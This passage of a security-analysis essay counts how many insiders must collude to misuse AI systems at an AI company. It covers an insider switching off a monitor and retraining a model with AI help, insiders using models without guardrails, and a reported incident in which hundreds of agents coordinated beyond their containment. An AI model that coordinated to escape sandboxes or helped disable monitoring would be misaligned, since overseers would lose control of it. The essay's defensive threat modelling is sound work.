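An insider may need accomplices for their permissions or for their skills. AI can reduce the need for skilled accomplices. Suppose an administrator at an AI company wants to retrain a model but doesn't know how. The administrator needs a monitoring analyst to switch off the monitor and an engineer to prepare the training. If an AI system can prepare the training instead, the administrator and the analyst are enough, and the collusion number falls from three to two. No permissions have changed, so a nightly check of the privilege graph would not detect the drop.

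Indirect evidence suggests that AI could give an insider skills or a team that would otherwise require human accomplices. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. In *Beyond Automation*, testers with a language model scored 66 on average and those without scored 27, although the highest individual score came from someone working without one. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated to pursue goals that they could not have achieved individually. None of these cases involved an insider using AI to replace an accomplice.

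AI cannot supply another person's approval unless the company lets an agent give it. A model with guardrails may also refuse to help, and somebody may read the log of the request. An insider who already has a model without guardrails doesn't face these obstacles, so even brief access could make later steps easier.

The effect is greatest for executives, who no longer have to rely on an engineer who might refuse or report the order.

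The remedy is to leave skill out of the count. Duggan and Scharmer assume that everyone with access knows enough to misuse it, and warn that an analyst cannot assume "the janitor does not know how to operate the reactor". Under that rule, an analyst counts only the people whose consent the company's systems require. The administrator's number would have been two from the start, and better AI would not have changed it. To raise the number to three, the company would have to require a third person's consent.

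AI can also weaken controls that the diagram shows correctly. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that a company can strengthen its sandboxes but will face much more capable agents in six months. Controls that confine AI systems therefore need retesting whenever a more capable model arrives, even if the controls haven't changed.

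### Why a flawed diagram can still find weak points

The best reason to draw the diagram despite so many sources of error is that most of them make the count too high. Discovering a new route can lower a count but not raise it, as in the Livermore study, and so can discovering a forgotten exception or an executive's unrecorded authority. A count of four may therefore be badly wrong, while a count of one is likely to be right or too high.

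A low count is also easy to check. If the diagram shows a single reviewer between an engineer and unrestricted model use, someone can inspect that review. Sometimes they will find a second control that the analyst overlooked or the company added later, in which case the check will have wasted only an hour.

Anthropic acknowledged after its incidents that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A crude attack tree could have shown this, with one leaf for a configuration mistake and nothing else between the model and the internet. Drawing the tree would not have required probabilities or agreement about how strong the control was, but someone would have had to include the outside partner's tests.
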